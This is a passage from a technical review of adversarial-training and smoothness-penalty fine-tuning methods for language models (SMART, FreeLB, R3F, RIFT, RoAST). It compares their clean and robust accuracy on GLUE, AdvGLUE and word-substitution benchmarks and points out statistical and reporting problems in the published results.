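At a radius of 0.05, training discards almost 99% of the irrelevant features and keeps nearly all the useful ones. At 0.15 it also discards the weak useful features, so little remains except the strong feature. The small radius helps only when data are scarce, because with 250,000 examples the irrelevant features' chance agreements with the labels are already negligible. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar threshold in linear classifiers on MNIST, where the robust classifier put no weight on the more weakly correlated features.

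*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) makes a related argument for text. A small dataset contains few of the variations in wording that a model will encounter later, and training on the worst-case neighbours of each example partly makes up for this. Like FreeLB, this approach relies on perturbations too small to change the correct label.

SMART's penalty also discourages a large $\sum_i|w_i|$. By the small-change approximation used earlier, the weighted penalty for a linear two-class model is about

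$$\lambda\,p(1-p)\Big(\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)^2,$$

where $w$ now gives the log-odds and $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. The radius and the weight therefore matter only through the product $\lambda\epsilon^2$, and doubling $\epsilon$ has the same effect as quadrupling $\lambda$. At larger radii the two are no longer interchangeable, because only the radius determines how far from each example the prediction has to stay steady.

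As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the smoothness penalty vanishes, leaving the proximal term as SMART's only safeguard against overfitting. As $\lambda$ becomes very large, training favours models whose penalty is close to zero, whatever their task loss. If the balls around differently labelled examples overlap, as in the strips example, a model can reach zero penalty only by giving all of those examples the same prediction. If the balls don't overlap, a sufficiently flexible network could be constant inside each one and still classify every training example correctly. A large $\lambda$ is therefore most likely to reduce clean accuracy when the radius is also large. Overlap also depends on how far apart differently labelled sentences lie in embedding space, which is discussed later with word-substitution attacks.

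Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on CIFAR-10 while keeping the radius at 0.031.

| Penalty weight ($1/\lambda_T$) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 added about 4.2 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 1.1. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by just 0.25 points, so the loss also depends on the task. SMART also uses weights of 1 to 5, but with a radius of $10^{-5}$. Pixels and embeddings have different scales, so the clean-accuracy losses in the table can't be used to predict SMART's.

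*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) reports a similar dependence on perturbation strength in a 10-layer language model fine-tuned on partly corrupted sequences. Clean accuracy was 0.999 before this training, 0.997 after training with 50% corruption, 0.922 with 70% and 0.600 with 90%. The model trained at 50% also tolerated corruption better than those trained at 70% and 90%. Corrupting part of a sequence is much cruder than adding a small vector to its embeddings, so these percentages don't translate into a safe value of $\epsilon$.

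### How robust objectives slow early learning in image models

The theory above concerns what a trained model can achieve. Two 2025 studies looked at what happens during fine-tuning, but both used image models, so neither is evidence about text.

In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ordinary pre-trained models with adversarial training. Even at a radius of 1/255, a tiny change in pixel brightness, clean accuracy was up to 14% lower than with standard fine-tuning. Adversarial training also delayed learning. Standard fine-tuning raised validation accuracy from the first epoch (one pass over the training data). With adversarial training at a radius of 4/255, accuracy first exceeded 5% around epoch 10 on Caltech, a dataset of varied objects, around epoch 25 on car models, and after epoch 30 on aircraft models. Longer delays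 were associated with larger losses of clean accuracy (correlation above 0.9).

The proposed remedy, epsilon scheduling, starts with a radius of zero and later increases it linearly to the target. The results are for SWIN, a vision transformer, at a target of 4/255.

| Dataset | Clean, fixed radius | Clean, scheduled | Robust, fixed radius | Robust, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% | 73.8% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
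| Caltech | 80.0% | 85.4% | 57.2% | 56.4% |
| Dogs | 61.9% | 72.7% | 26.9% | 24.3% |

On Aircraft, the schedule greatly improved both clean and robust accuracy, so most of the loss under the fixed radius came from failed optimisation rather than an inherent conflict between the two. On Caltech and Dogs, where the fixed radius had worked better, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell slightly, which looks more like a real trade-off.

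The other study, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* by Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, tracked robustness during ordinary fine-tuning, with no robust objective. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 steps for several fine-tuning methods. Robust accuracy at a radius of 1/255 rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. This fits the idea that a model first learns features that are both useful and robust, and later gains accuracy from fragile ones. Accuracy on images in unfamiliar styles, by contrast, closely followed clean accuracy.

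Li and colleagues also extend the Tsipras model to explain why updating more parameters might make a model more fragile, but their derivation wrongly treats the pre-trained and fine-tuned contributions of the same feature as independent. In their full fine-tuning case, the update doubles every weight, which changes neither the classifier's predictions nor its robustness. The measurements don't depend on this derivation.

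More recent work hasn't settled why adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, still finds that adversarial fine-tuning significantly reduces clean performance, and describes the causes as largely under-explored.

The delay may be smaller with SMART, because SMART keeps the full task loss on clean sentences and adds the penalty to it, while Ngnawé and colleagues trained only on attacked images. ALUM's delayed penalty resembles epsilon scheduling. Testing whether the order matters for text would require fine-tuning the same language model with a constant penalty and with a delayed one.

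## How much clean accuracy do these methods gain or lose in practice?

On standard benchmarks, SMART, FreeLB and R3F usually raise clean accuracy by less than one point on large datasets and by a few points on small ones. Part of the published gain disappears when the baseline is better tuned. Training against word substitutions, which are much larger perturbations, has lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 15 points.

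### Scores on GLUE

Jiang et al. and Zhu et al. both fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on GLUE and compared their results with published scores for standard fine-tuning. The table gives development-set scores. CoLA and STS-B use correlations between predictions and labels, multiplied by 100, and the other tasks use accuracy.

| Task | Development examples | Standard | FreeLB | SMART | Change with SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
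| QQP | 40,000 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 | +0.2 |
| MNLI | about 10,000 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.1 | +0.9 |
| QNLI | 5,700 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.6 | +0.9 |
| STS-B | 1,500 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.8 | +0.4 |
| CoLA | about 1,000 | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.6 | +2.6 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 | +0.5 |
| MRPC | 408 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 89.2 | −1.7 |
| RTE | 277 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 | +5.4 |

Jiang and colleagues say that SMART beats standard fine-tuning on all eight tasks, but on MRPC they seem to have compared two different metrics. Their table compares SMART's F1 score of 92.1 with a baseline F1 of 90.9, but Zhu and colleagues list the same 90.9 as accuracy. SMART's accuracy on MRPC is 89.2, which is about seven sentence pairs worse than the baseline. FreeLB improves on the baseline on all eight tasks, though by less than SMART does on most of them.

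### Are the gains larger than sampling error?

Development-set scores depend on which examples were sampled. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ examples, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 0.3 points on MNLI, 0.6 on SST-2 and 2.0 on RTE. SMART's gain is about three standard errors on MNLI but less than one on SST-2.

The standard error of a single score is a rough guide here, because both models classify the same examples. A sharper test counts only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. On SST-2, SMART classifies four more sentences correctly than the baseline. At best, it corrects four of the baseline's errors and makes no new ones. Even then, if each disagreement were a coin toss, all four would favour the same model one time in eight, so the SST-2 result is no evidence of an improvement.

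On RTE, the baseline makes 37 errors and SMART makes 22, a gain of about 15 sentence pairs. If the two models had no errors in common, they would disagree on 59 pairs, and a split at least as uneven as 37 to 22 would occur by chance about 7% of the time. But they probably share many errors, and if they share 17, the split is 20 to 5 and the probability falls to 0.4%. The RTE gain is therefore unlikely to be due to sampling error.

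### Best runs, typical runs and stronger baselines

Besides sampling error, the random seed used in training also affects a model's score. Over five runs of standard fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.7 points on RTE and 1.3 on CoLA. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.6 points on RTE and 2.0 on CoLA. Comparing one method's best of ten runs with another's typical run would therefore show a gain of about that size even if the two methods performed equally well.

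This problem affects FreeLB's scores less because Zhu and colleagues report medians over five seeds. In their own runs, the median rose from 85.6 with standard fine-tuning to 88.1 with FreeLB on RTE, and from 67.6 to 71.1 on CoLA. The CoLA gain is nearly three times the standard deviation of the baseline runs, so it is one of the better supported results in this literature. SMART's scores are single results from a search over 36 combinations of learning rate, batch size and $\lambda$, so some of its 5.4-point gain on RTE may come from picking a good run.

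Aghajanyan and colleagues report the best and the median of ten seeds for R3F. They also add a stronger baseline, Standard++, which trains for longer and restores the Adam optimiser's correction for running averages that are biased towards zero in the first updates. The last column of the table shows Zhu and colleagues' medians for FreeLB.

| Task | Standard, median | Standard++, median | R3F, median | R3F, best of ten | FreeLB, median |
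|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.2 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 90.6 |
| MRPC | 84.4 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| CoLA | 66.2 | 68.4 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 96.8 |

Better optimiser settings alone achieve about two thirds of R3F's median gain on MNLI and MRPC and half of it on CoLA. On SST-2, R3F's median is 0.7 points below that of Standard++, although its best run is slightly higher. The medians contradict the claim by Aghajanyan and colleagues that R3F and R4F "unanimously improve over" both baselines. R4F's median on MNLI is 90.0, below even standard fine-tuning.

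"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" also reports that its methods match or exceed SMART and FreeLB in median runs. But it has no median runs of FreeLB, and its comparison of best scores puts R3F's best of ten runs against FreeLB's published median. FreeLB has the higher median on three of the four tasks in the table. The scores are therefore not evidence that R3F is better than FreeLB. They don't establish that FreeLB is better either, because the gaps are small and the two groups trained their models separately.

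When Aghajanyan and colleagues ran SMART, its median accuracy was 90.85 on MNLI and 96.6 on SST-2, compared with the 91.1 and 96.9 that Jiang and colleagues published. By the medians from these runs, SMART gains 0.05 points over Standard++ on MNLI and loses 0.3 on SST-2. Much of SMART's published advantage on larger datasets may therefore come from comparing it with a baseline that could have been trained better.

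### Development sets and hidden test sets

Researchers choose settings and runs by their development scores, so those scores tend to be too high. GLUE has test sets with hidden labels, and an evaluation server scores predictions on them. On these test sets, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. Its accuracy rose from 66.4 to 70.1 on RTE and fell from 84.8 to 83.5 on MRPC. An ensemble of seven FreeLB-trained RoBERTa models scored 88.8 overall, compared with 88.5 for the ensemble that RoBERTa's developers submitted. On CoLA, the ensemble's gain was only 0.2 points, although FreeLB had gained over 3 on the development set. Combining several models may already correct some of the errors that FreeLB corrects in a single model.

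On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, FreeLB's gain on the development set almost disappeared on the test set. FreeLB reached 78.8% on the development set, against 77.6% for Zhu and colleagues' own run of standard fine-tuning. The published baseline was 78.4%, which would reduce the gain from 1.2 points to 0.4. On the test set, the best FreeLB model scored 72.2% and standard fine-tuning scored 72.1%. The FreeLB model with the highest development score got only 71.8% on the test set.

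SMART's single RoBERTa model scored 87.9 on the RTE test set and 65.1 on the CoLA test set, down from 92.0 and 70.6 on the development sets. We can't tell how much of SMART's development-set gain holds on the test sets, because Jiang and colleagues list no test scores for a single RoBERTa model with standard fine-tuning. The RoBERTa ensemble scored higher than SMART's single model on both test sets, with 88.2 on RTE and 67.8 on CoLA.

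SMART's 5.4-point gain on RTE may come partly from extra training data rather than from the penalty alone. MNLI is a similar task with over 150 times as many training examples, so fine-tuning on MNLI first gives a model a large head start on RTE. Zhu and colleagues did this for their test submissions on RTE, MRPC and STS-B, but not for their development scores. The baseline of 86.6 also comes from a model trained on RTE alone, but Jiang and colleagues don't say which starting point they used for SMART's score of 92.0.

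In the SMART paper's experiments with BERT-base, training on related tasks raised the RTE score more than SMART did, and it reduced the gain from SMART. Standard fine-tuning scored 63.5 and SMART 71.2, a gain of 7.7 points. MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained on several tasks together before it is fine-tuned on each, scored 79.1 without SMART and 80.2 with it, a gain of 1.1 points, or about three sentence pairs. This fits the view that SMART mainly prevents overfitting on small datasets, since a model that starts with more relevant knowledge needs less of that protection.

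### Gains with little data, in other languages and in summarisation

Jiang and colleagues trained MT-DNN with and without SMART on samples of different sizes from SNLI, another large dataset on whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training examples | MT-DNN | MT-DNN with SMART | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 549 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 0.6 |
| 5,493 | 85.2 | 86.0 | 0.8 |
| 54,936 | 88.4 | 88.7 | 0.3 |
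| 549,367 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 0.1 |

The gain is largest in the two smallest samples, as expected if the penalty reduces overfitting. Even with 549 examples, though, it is below one point, much less than the gains on RTE suggest. The SMART version also used SMART in its earlier multi-task training, which covered fewer tasks than the original MT-DNN's, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the penalty.

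Aghajanyan and colleagues expected R3F to help particularly with transfer between languages, because a model that moves far from its pre-trained state might forget languages absent from the fine-tuning data. They tested this on XNLI by fine-tuning XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on English examples only and measuring its accuracy in 15 languages. Average accuracy rose from 80.9 with standard fine-tuning to 81.2 with R3F and 81.4 with R4F, over five runs for each of the new methods. Without repeating pre-training, R4F matched the score of InfoXLM, a model with a new pre-training method.

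R4F improved on the baseline in 14 languages and R3F in 11. The largest gains were in Russian, Thai and Hindi, at 1.1 to 1.3 points for R4F. In Swahili, accuracy fell by 1.3 points with R3F and 1.2 with R4F. Swahili was one of XLM-R's two weakest languages, and weak languages should benefit most if the methods protect knowledge that is easily lost. The average gain may be real, but the results by language only partly support that explanation. XNLI also had no Standard++ baseline, so better optimiser settings might achieve some of the same gain.

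For summarisation, they added the R3F penalty to the fine-tuning of BART. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Dataset | Standard fine-tuning | R3F | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news articles) | 44.16 | 44.38 | 0.22 |
| Gigaword (headlines) | 39.29 | 40.45 | 1.16 |
| Reddit TIFU (forum posts) | 24.19 | 30.31 | 6.12 |

The gain on Reddit TIFU is far larger than the gains on the other two datasets. Part of it may come from a weak BART baseline, since PEGASUS, a model pre-trained for summarisation, beat BART there with a score of 26.63 but almost exactly matched it on the other two. Each result is a single score, reported without the spread across seeds, and a higher ROUGE score does not necessarily mean a more accurate summary.

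### How strong can SMART's penalty be?

Jiang and colleagues found that performance differed only slightly for $\lambda$ between 1 and 10 and for $\epsilon$ between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. They describe the penalty as unreasonably strong when $\lambda$ is at least 100 or $\epsilon$ is at least $10^{-3}$, and unreasonably weak when $\lambda$ is at most 0.1 or $\epsilon$ is at most $10^{-6}$. They don't give the scores for these settings, so we can't plot accuracy against penalty strength from their results.

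The ranges are also hard to reconcile with each other. For small perturbations, the weighted penalty is proportional to $\lambda\epsilon^2$, so raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ should have the same effect as raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 100. Yet the first change reportedly makes little difference and the second is too much. If dropout caused most of the difference between the two predictions, as suggested earlier, the penalty would depend on $\lambda$ and hardly on $\epsilon$. That would explain why the tenfold increase in $\epsilon$ did so little, but not why $10^{-6}$ is too weak. Developers should therefore tune both values on their own task rather than rely on the published ranges.

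### What large perturbations cost

*How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) trains text classifiers to resist attacks that replace words with near-synonyms. Its baseline method has the same form of objective as virtual adversarial training, with a penalty weight $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$, but the perturbation is much larger. Each word's embedding can move to any weighted average of the embeddings of that word and its permitted substitutes, so the list of synonyms sets the size of the perturbation, instead of a radius $\epsilon$.

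Dong and colleagues observed that this training moves the model's weights steadily away from their pre-trained values, and that a larger $\beta$ moves them further. They argue that the model forgets useful features as a result. Their remedy, Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), keeps a frozen copy of the pre-trained model and adds a matching task. For each batch of $N$ sentences with the same label, let $t_i$ be the frozen model's features for sentence $i$ and $\hat s_i$ the new model's features for the perturbed version. The added loss, up to a constant, is

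$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big(\log\sum_{j}\exp(a_{ij}) - a_{ii}\Big),$$

where $a_{ij}$ is a learned score for the similarity between $\hat s_i$ and $t_j$. The loss is small when the new features of each sentence are more similar to the old features of that sentence than to those of any other in the batch. The new model then has to retain information that tells sentences apart.

The matching task uses only sentences with the same label. Without this restriction, it would spread sentences of one class across the whole feature space, which could make the classes harder to separate. When Dong and colleagues removed the restriction, BERT's accuracy under attack fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

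The table compares standard fine-tuning with RIFT. The attacked scores cover 1,000 test examples per dataset and come from PWWS, an attack that ranks the words in a text by their influence on the prediction and replaces them with synonyms.

| Model and dataset | Clean, standard | Clean, RIFT | Attacked, standard | Attacked, RIFT | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 93.1 | 78.3 | 40.7 | 70.1 | 33% |
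| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.9 | 84.2 | 45.6 | 66.3 | 34% |
| BERT, SNLI | 89.2 | 80.5 | 19.4 | 74.3 | 14% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 91.3 | 87.9 | 20.4 | 81.1 | 5% |

The break-even share is the proportion of inputs that would have to be attacked for the two models to be equally accurate overall. If a third of IMDB reviews came from an attacker, RIFT would roughly match standard fine-tuning with either model. With fewer attacks, it would make more mistakes in total. On SNLI with RoBERTa, the corresponding share is only one in twenty. (A security team may still prefer the robust model below these shares, if errors caused by an attacker do more harm than ordinary ones.)

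The loss in clean accuracy is probably smaller on SNLI than on IMDB because SNLI texts are short and offer few substitutions. An average SNLI input has about $6.5^4$, or 1,800, combinations of substitutes, while an average IMDB review has about $6^{108}$. A model has to lose much more of its sensitivity to wording to give the same prediction for every variant of a long review.

Dong and colleagues also varied the balance between clean and robust accuracy for BERT on IMDB and plotted the two against each other. Raising robust accuracy lowered clean accuracy for every method, but RIFT achieved a better combination than the others. The table shows one end of that curve, because they chose $\beta$ and the stopping point for the best robust accuracy. A developer who cares more about clean accuracy could use a smaller $\beta$ and lose less of it.

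RIFT's own effect on clean accuracy is less certain. For BERT on IMDB, one table gives the adversarial baseline a clean accuracy of 74.6%, which would make RIFT's gain 3.7 points. The ablation gives 78.1% for the same method with RIFT's weight set to zero, which would make the gain 0.2 points. The 78.1% is more plausible, because the baseline's accuracy under another attack was 74.8%, and an attack can't raise accuracy on the same examples. For RoBERTa on IMDB, RIFT raised the baseline's clean accuracy from 80.1% to 84.2%, and on SNLI it gained about one point with either model. All of these gains are much smaller than the remaining gap to standard fine-tuning, so forgetting, at least as RIFT addresses it, explains only a minor part of the loss in clean accuracy.

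### SMART and R3F on newer models

Nearly all of these results are for BERT-type models. In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SMART and R3F on three newer language models, as baselines for their own regulariser. They fine-tuned the models on two multiple-choice datasets, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, and scored the probabilities the models gave to the answer options. The figures are mean clean accuracies over three seeds. The augmented version trains on the ordinary task loss with altered copies of the questions.

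| Model and dataset | Standard | R3F | SMART | Augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ARC | 52.3 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, CommonsenseQA | 57.9 | 57.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ARC | 74.1 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, CommonsenseQA | 73.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 75.3 | 75.2 | 68.7 | 75.8 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 76.4 | 76.9 | 69.3 | 77.3 |

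R3F never changed the average by more than half a point, which is what the earlier calculation would predict if the noise was as small as in the original paper. SMART gained up to 1.6 points on the two Qwen models, but most of these differences are within the spread between seeds. On Mistral-7B, SMART lost about seven points on both datasets. The CommonsenseQA loss is very unlikely to be chance, since the standard deviation across seeds was 0.3 for SMART and 0.9 for standard fine-tuning.

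A poor choice of settings could explain the loss on Mistral-7B, since the right perturbation size depends on the length of a model's embedding vectors. Even so, a developer can't assume SMART's gains on RoBERTa will carry over to a larger model without fresh tuning. Data augmentation raised the average in all six comparisons and needs no search for a perturbation. In their robustness tests, Li and colleagues altered the questions with typing errors, distracting text and changes of format. On clean questions, the augmented model did at least as well as SMART, within rounding.

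### Training time

The gains also have to justify slower training. Jiang and colleagues report that SMART takes about three times as long as standard fine-tuning and uses roughly twice the GPU memory. The threefold increase in time matches the corrected count of passes given earlier, whereas Aghajanyan and colleagues' count implies a twofold increase.

Taking more ascent steps seems to lengthen training without improving accuracy much. Jiang and colleagues saw only a minor improvement. Zhang, Naresh and He (2022), in *ScaLA*, varied the number of steps on QNLI and got the best accuracy with one, while training time rose almost in proportion to the number of steps. They estimate that even one step at least doubles training time.

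Zhang and colleagues' method, ScaLA, uses the adversarial penalty to make training faster overall. Fine-tuning usually processes 16 or 32 examples at a time, which is too few to keep many GPUs busy. With a batch of 32, using more than four GPUs did not speed up training further, because they spent most of their time exchanging results. Batches of 1,000 or more use the hardware better but lower accuracy on new data. Zhang and colleagues link this to sharp minima, solutions where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. By their measure, the minimum BERT reached with batches of about 1,000 was 2.6 times as sharp as the one it reached with small batches.

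ScaLA adds SMART's smoothness penalty to large-batch training to recover the accuracy lost with large batches. On GLUE, it fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-large 2.7 to 9.8 times faster than the baseline, with accuracy comparable to other large-batch methods. The speed-up comes from the larger batches and requires several GPUs. On a single GPU, larger batches help much less, and the penalty's extra passes would still add computation.

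## What do these methods protect against?

SMART, FreeLB and R3F usually raise a fine-tuned model's accuracy on text in which an attacker has already swapped some words. They help much less on examples that people write to fool a model, and SMART and R3F can lower accuracy on text from a new source. These findings come from tests dating from 2019 to 2023, nearly all of which use BERT or RoBERTa.

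### A benchmark with five measurements

In *ROAST*, Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) compared 14 ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on SST-2 and MNLI. They trained each version with three random seeds, chose the settings by development-set accuracy, and took five measurements.

| Measurement | What it tests | Data for the SST-2 models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Ordinary inputs | SST-2 development set |
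| Shifted accuracy | The same task with text from other sources | Five sets of reviews and poems |
| Adversarial accuracy | Examples that an attacker or annotator chose because they fool a model | Five sets |
| Calibration error | The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy (lower is better) | All 11 sets above |
| Anomaly detection | Whether the model is less confident on text from outside the task | Six sets, such as news and image captions |

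The results below cover the three methods and two others, linear probing and RoAST. Linear probing trains only the new top layer, with the rest of the model frozen, and then fine-tunes everything. It doesn't perturb the input. RoAST is Kim and colleagues' own method.

| Task and method | Clean | Shifted | Adversarial | Calibration error | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, standard | 96.3 | 91.8 | 66.3 | 7.1 | 86.7 |
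| SST-2, FreeLB | 96.3 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 6.5 | 89.8 |
| SST-2, SMART | 96.9 | 91.5 | 70.1 | 6.3 | 90.9 |
| SST-2, R3F | 96.6 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 5.8 | 88.5 |
| SST-2, linear probing first | 96.3 | 91.9 | 72.5 | 4.1 | 89.5 |
| SST-2, RoAST | 96.9 | 92.4 | 72.6 | 5.5 | 90.4 |
| MNLI, standard | 90.0 | 64.3 | 48.6 | 12.6 | 92.1 |
| MNLI, FreeLB | 90.3 | 64.9 | 49.5 | 12.3 | 93.2 |
| MNLI, SMART | 90.7 | 63.3 | 52.3 | 11.4 | 91.4 |
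| MNLI, R3F | 90.4 | 63.5 | 50.3 | 11.4 | 91.8 |
| MNLI, linear probing first | 90.4 | 64.7 | 48.8 | 12.6 | 93.6 |
| MNLI, RoAST | 90.6 | 64.0 | 51.3 | 11.0 | 93.3 |

On MNLI, fine-tuning with SMART or R3F improves accuracy on adversarial examples and slightly improves clean accuracy, but it lowers accuracy under distribution shift by about a point. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would miss this loss.

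The versions of SMART and FreeLB in this comparison differ from the originals. Kim and colleagues used the same loss for all the perturbation methods, and it also trains on the label of the perturbed input. They tried penalty weights of at most 0.5, while Jiang and colleagues used 1 to 5.

RoAST uses the same loss with a much larger perturbation. One ascent step moves the embedding number with the largest gradient by 0.1, which is 10,000 times SMART's published radius, and moves the others in proportion. To keep such strong training from erasing what the model learned in pre-training, RoAST updates only some of the parameters. It scores each parameter by its squared gradients over an epoch and converts the ranking into a number $s$ between 0 (least important) and 1. In the next epoch, it updates the parameter with probability

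$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2\beta(s-\alpha))}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 10$, the top-ranked parameter has an 88% chance of being updated and the median one has a 0.03% chance. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, so it would favour the least important parameters. Kim and colleagues tested that choice as a deliberate variant, and it did worse.)

The RoAST paper summarises its five measurements by the average share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that each method closes. On SST-2, this is 18.4% for RoAST, 16.8% for linear probing, 13.1% for SMART, 9.4% for R3F and 9.2% for FreeLB. The separate measurements are more informative, because the average gives a lot of weight to small changes near a perfect score. For example, SMART's gain in clean accuracy on SST-2 is about five sentences out of 872, yet it adds more to the average than SMART's 3.8-point gain in adversarial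 accuracy.

### Word substitutions

Two of the five adversarial sets for SST-2 come from TextFooler, a word-substitution attack. Like PWWS, it targets the most influential words, but it chooses replacements with similar embeddings. Kim and colleagues ran it against standard BERT and RoBERTa, then tested every model on the same altered texts. The other sets come from annotators trying to fool a model (DynaSent for sentiment and ANLI for entailment) and from AdvGLUE, a mixed benchmark described below. Averaging the published scores within each group shows which groups account for the gains.

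| Task and method | TextFooler | DynaSent or ANLI | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, standard | 59.5 | 77.9 | 56.8 |
| SST-2, FreeLB | 66.2 | 77.7 | 62.4 |
| SST-2, SMART | 71.6 | 76.0 | 55.2 |
| SST-2, R3F | 67.5 | 77.1 | 56.5 |
| SST-2, linear probing first | 67.1 | 81.5 | 65.3 |
| MNLI, standard | 60.7 | 32.8 | 48.2 |
| MNLI, FreeLB | 60.5 | 33.7 | 51.2 |
| MNLI, SMART | 68.0 | 34.5 | 47.5 |
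| MNLI, R3F | 64.8 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| MNLI, linear probing first | 60.5 | 32.2 | 50.3 |

Nearly all of SMART's and R3F's gains are on TextFooler. On SST-2, SMART gains 12 points on TextFooler and loses nearly two on each of the other groups. FreeLB also gains 5.6 points on AdvGLUE, but that set has only 148 sentences for SST-2, so the gain amounts to about eight sentences.

On SST-2, robustness improved even without perturbing the input. Linear probing matched R3F on TextFooler and beat all three perturbation methods on the other two groups. When Kim and colleagues added adversarial perturbations to linear probing, its overall adversarial accuracy fell from 72.5 to 70.7. RoAST's selective updates alone scored 70.3, about the same as perturbation alone (69.9). On MNLI, however, linear probing gained nothing on TextFooler, while SMART gained seven points.

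### The limit of a static adversarial test set

The TextFooler results overstate the protection because the saved attacks were selected for fooling the standard model. An attack searches for one particular model's mistakes, so any model that makes different mistakes will do better on the saved set, even if it makes just as many.

In *InfoBERT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) show how large this effect can be. They ran TextFooler on 1,000 SNLI examples, once against BERT and once against RoBERTa, and tested several models on both sets of adversarial examples.

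| Model under test | Attack aimed at BERT | Attack aimed at RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| BERT, FreeLB | 46.6 | 50.5 |
| RoBERTa, standard | 56.6 | 19.4 |
| RoBERTa, FreeLB | 60.4 | 41.2 |

With BERT, FreeLB gains 46.6 points on the examples aimed at standard BERT, but only 5.6 on those aimed at RoBERTa. With RoBERTa, it gains 21.8 points on the examples aimed at RoBERTa and 3.8 on those aimed at BERT. Most of FreeLB's apparent gain disappears when the attack targets a different type of model.

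Kim and colleagues' results for SST-2 have the same pattern. SMART gains 19.4 points on the examples aimed at RoBERTa and 4.9 on those aimed at BERT. All 13 alternatives to standard fine-tuning gain between 7 and 21 points on the RoBERTa examples. Dropping input words at random during training gains 14.6 there, more than FreeLB or R3F. If we leave out the RoBERTa examples, SMART and R3F have almost no advantage over standard fine-tuning. The average adversarial accuracy on SST-2 is then 71.4 for standard fine-tuning, 71.3 for SMART, 71.7 for R3F and 73.1 for FreeLB.

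A static set still measures protection against an attacker who reuses old examples, but not against one who searches for new mistakes in the defended model. A later section covers the second kind of attacker.

### AdvGLUE: many attacks, checked by people

A substitution can change the correct label, so a model that ignores it may get credit for a wrong answer. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which has the same first author as *InfoBERT*, tried to remove such examples. The team applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks and filtered the automatic word and syntax attacks in two stages. The first stage kept only examples that fooled BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. It also dropped word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words, and kept the sentence-level attacks closest in meaning to the originals. In the second stage, five people labelled each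 example, and the example stayed only if at least four agreed on the original label.

About 90% of the examples failed. The abstract attributes this to changed meanings and misled annotators, but the paper's breakdown shows that the automatic stage had already removed 60–80% of the examples. Annotators then rejected roughly half to two thirds of the rest. Unfiltered TextFooler sets therefore warrant caution, because a smoother model may score well on them partly by ignoring changes that should have altered its answer.

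On the AdvGLUE test set, standard RoBERTa scores 50.2 on average, compared with 91.4 on ordinary GLUE. Fine-tuning with FreeLB raises the AdvGLUE average to 50.5, and SMART raises it to 53.7. Wang and colleagues give SMART's improvement as 3.71 points in their text, but the scores in their table differ by 3.50. They conclude that "existing robust training methods only have incremental robustness improvement". That seems fair for RoBERTa but overstated for BERT, where SMART lowers the average from 33.7 to 30.3.

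SMART's gain with RoBERTa depends mostly on one small task. On RTE, it raises accuracy from 45.4% to 70.4%, or about 76 more correct answers out of 304. It also improves on QQP, but loses 7.6 points on SST-2 and 4.4 on MNLI. Without RTE, SMART averages 49.5 and standard fine-tuning averages 51.4.

RTE also makes the scores for each attack type harder to interpret, because each score in the next table is an average over the tasks to which that attack applies.

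| Type of attack | Standard | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with similar embeddings (TextFooler) | 56.5 | 52.0 | 62.9 |
| Typing errors | 57.2 | 53.2 | 58.0 |
| Replacements that BERT proposes from context | 60.5 | 52.9 | 65.1 |
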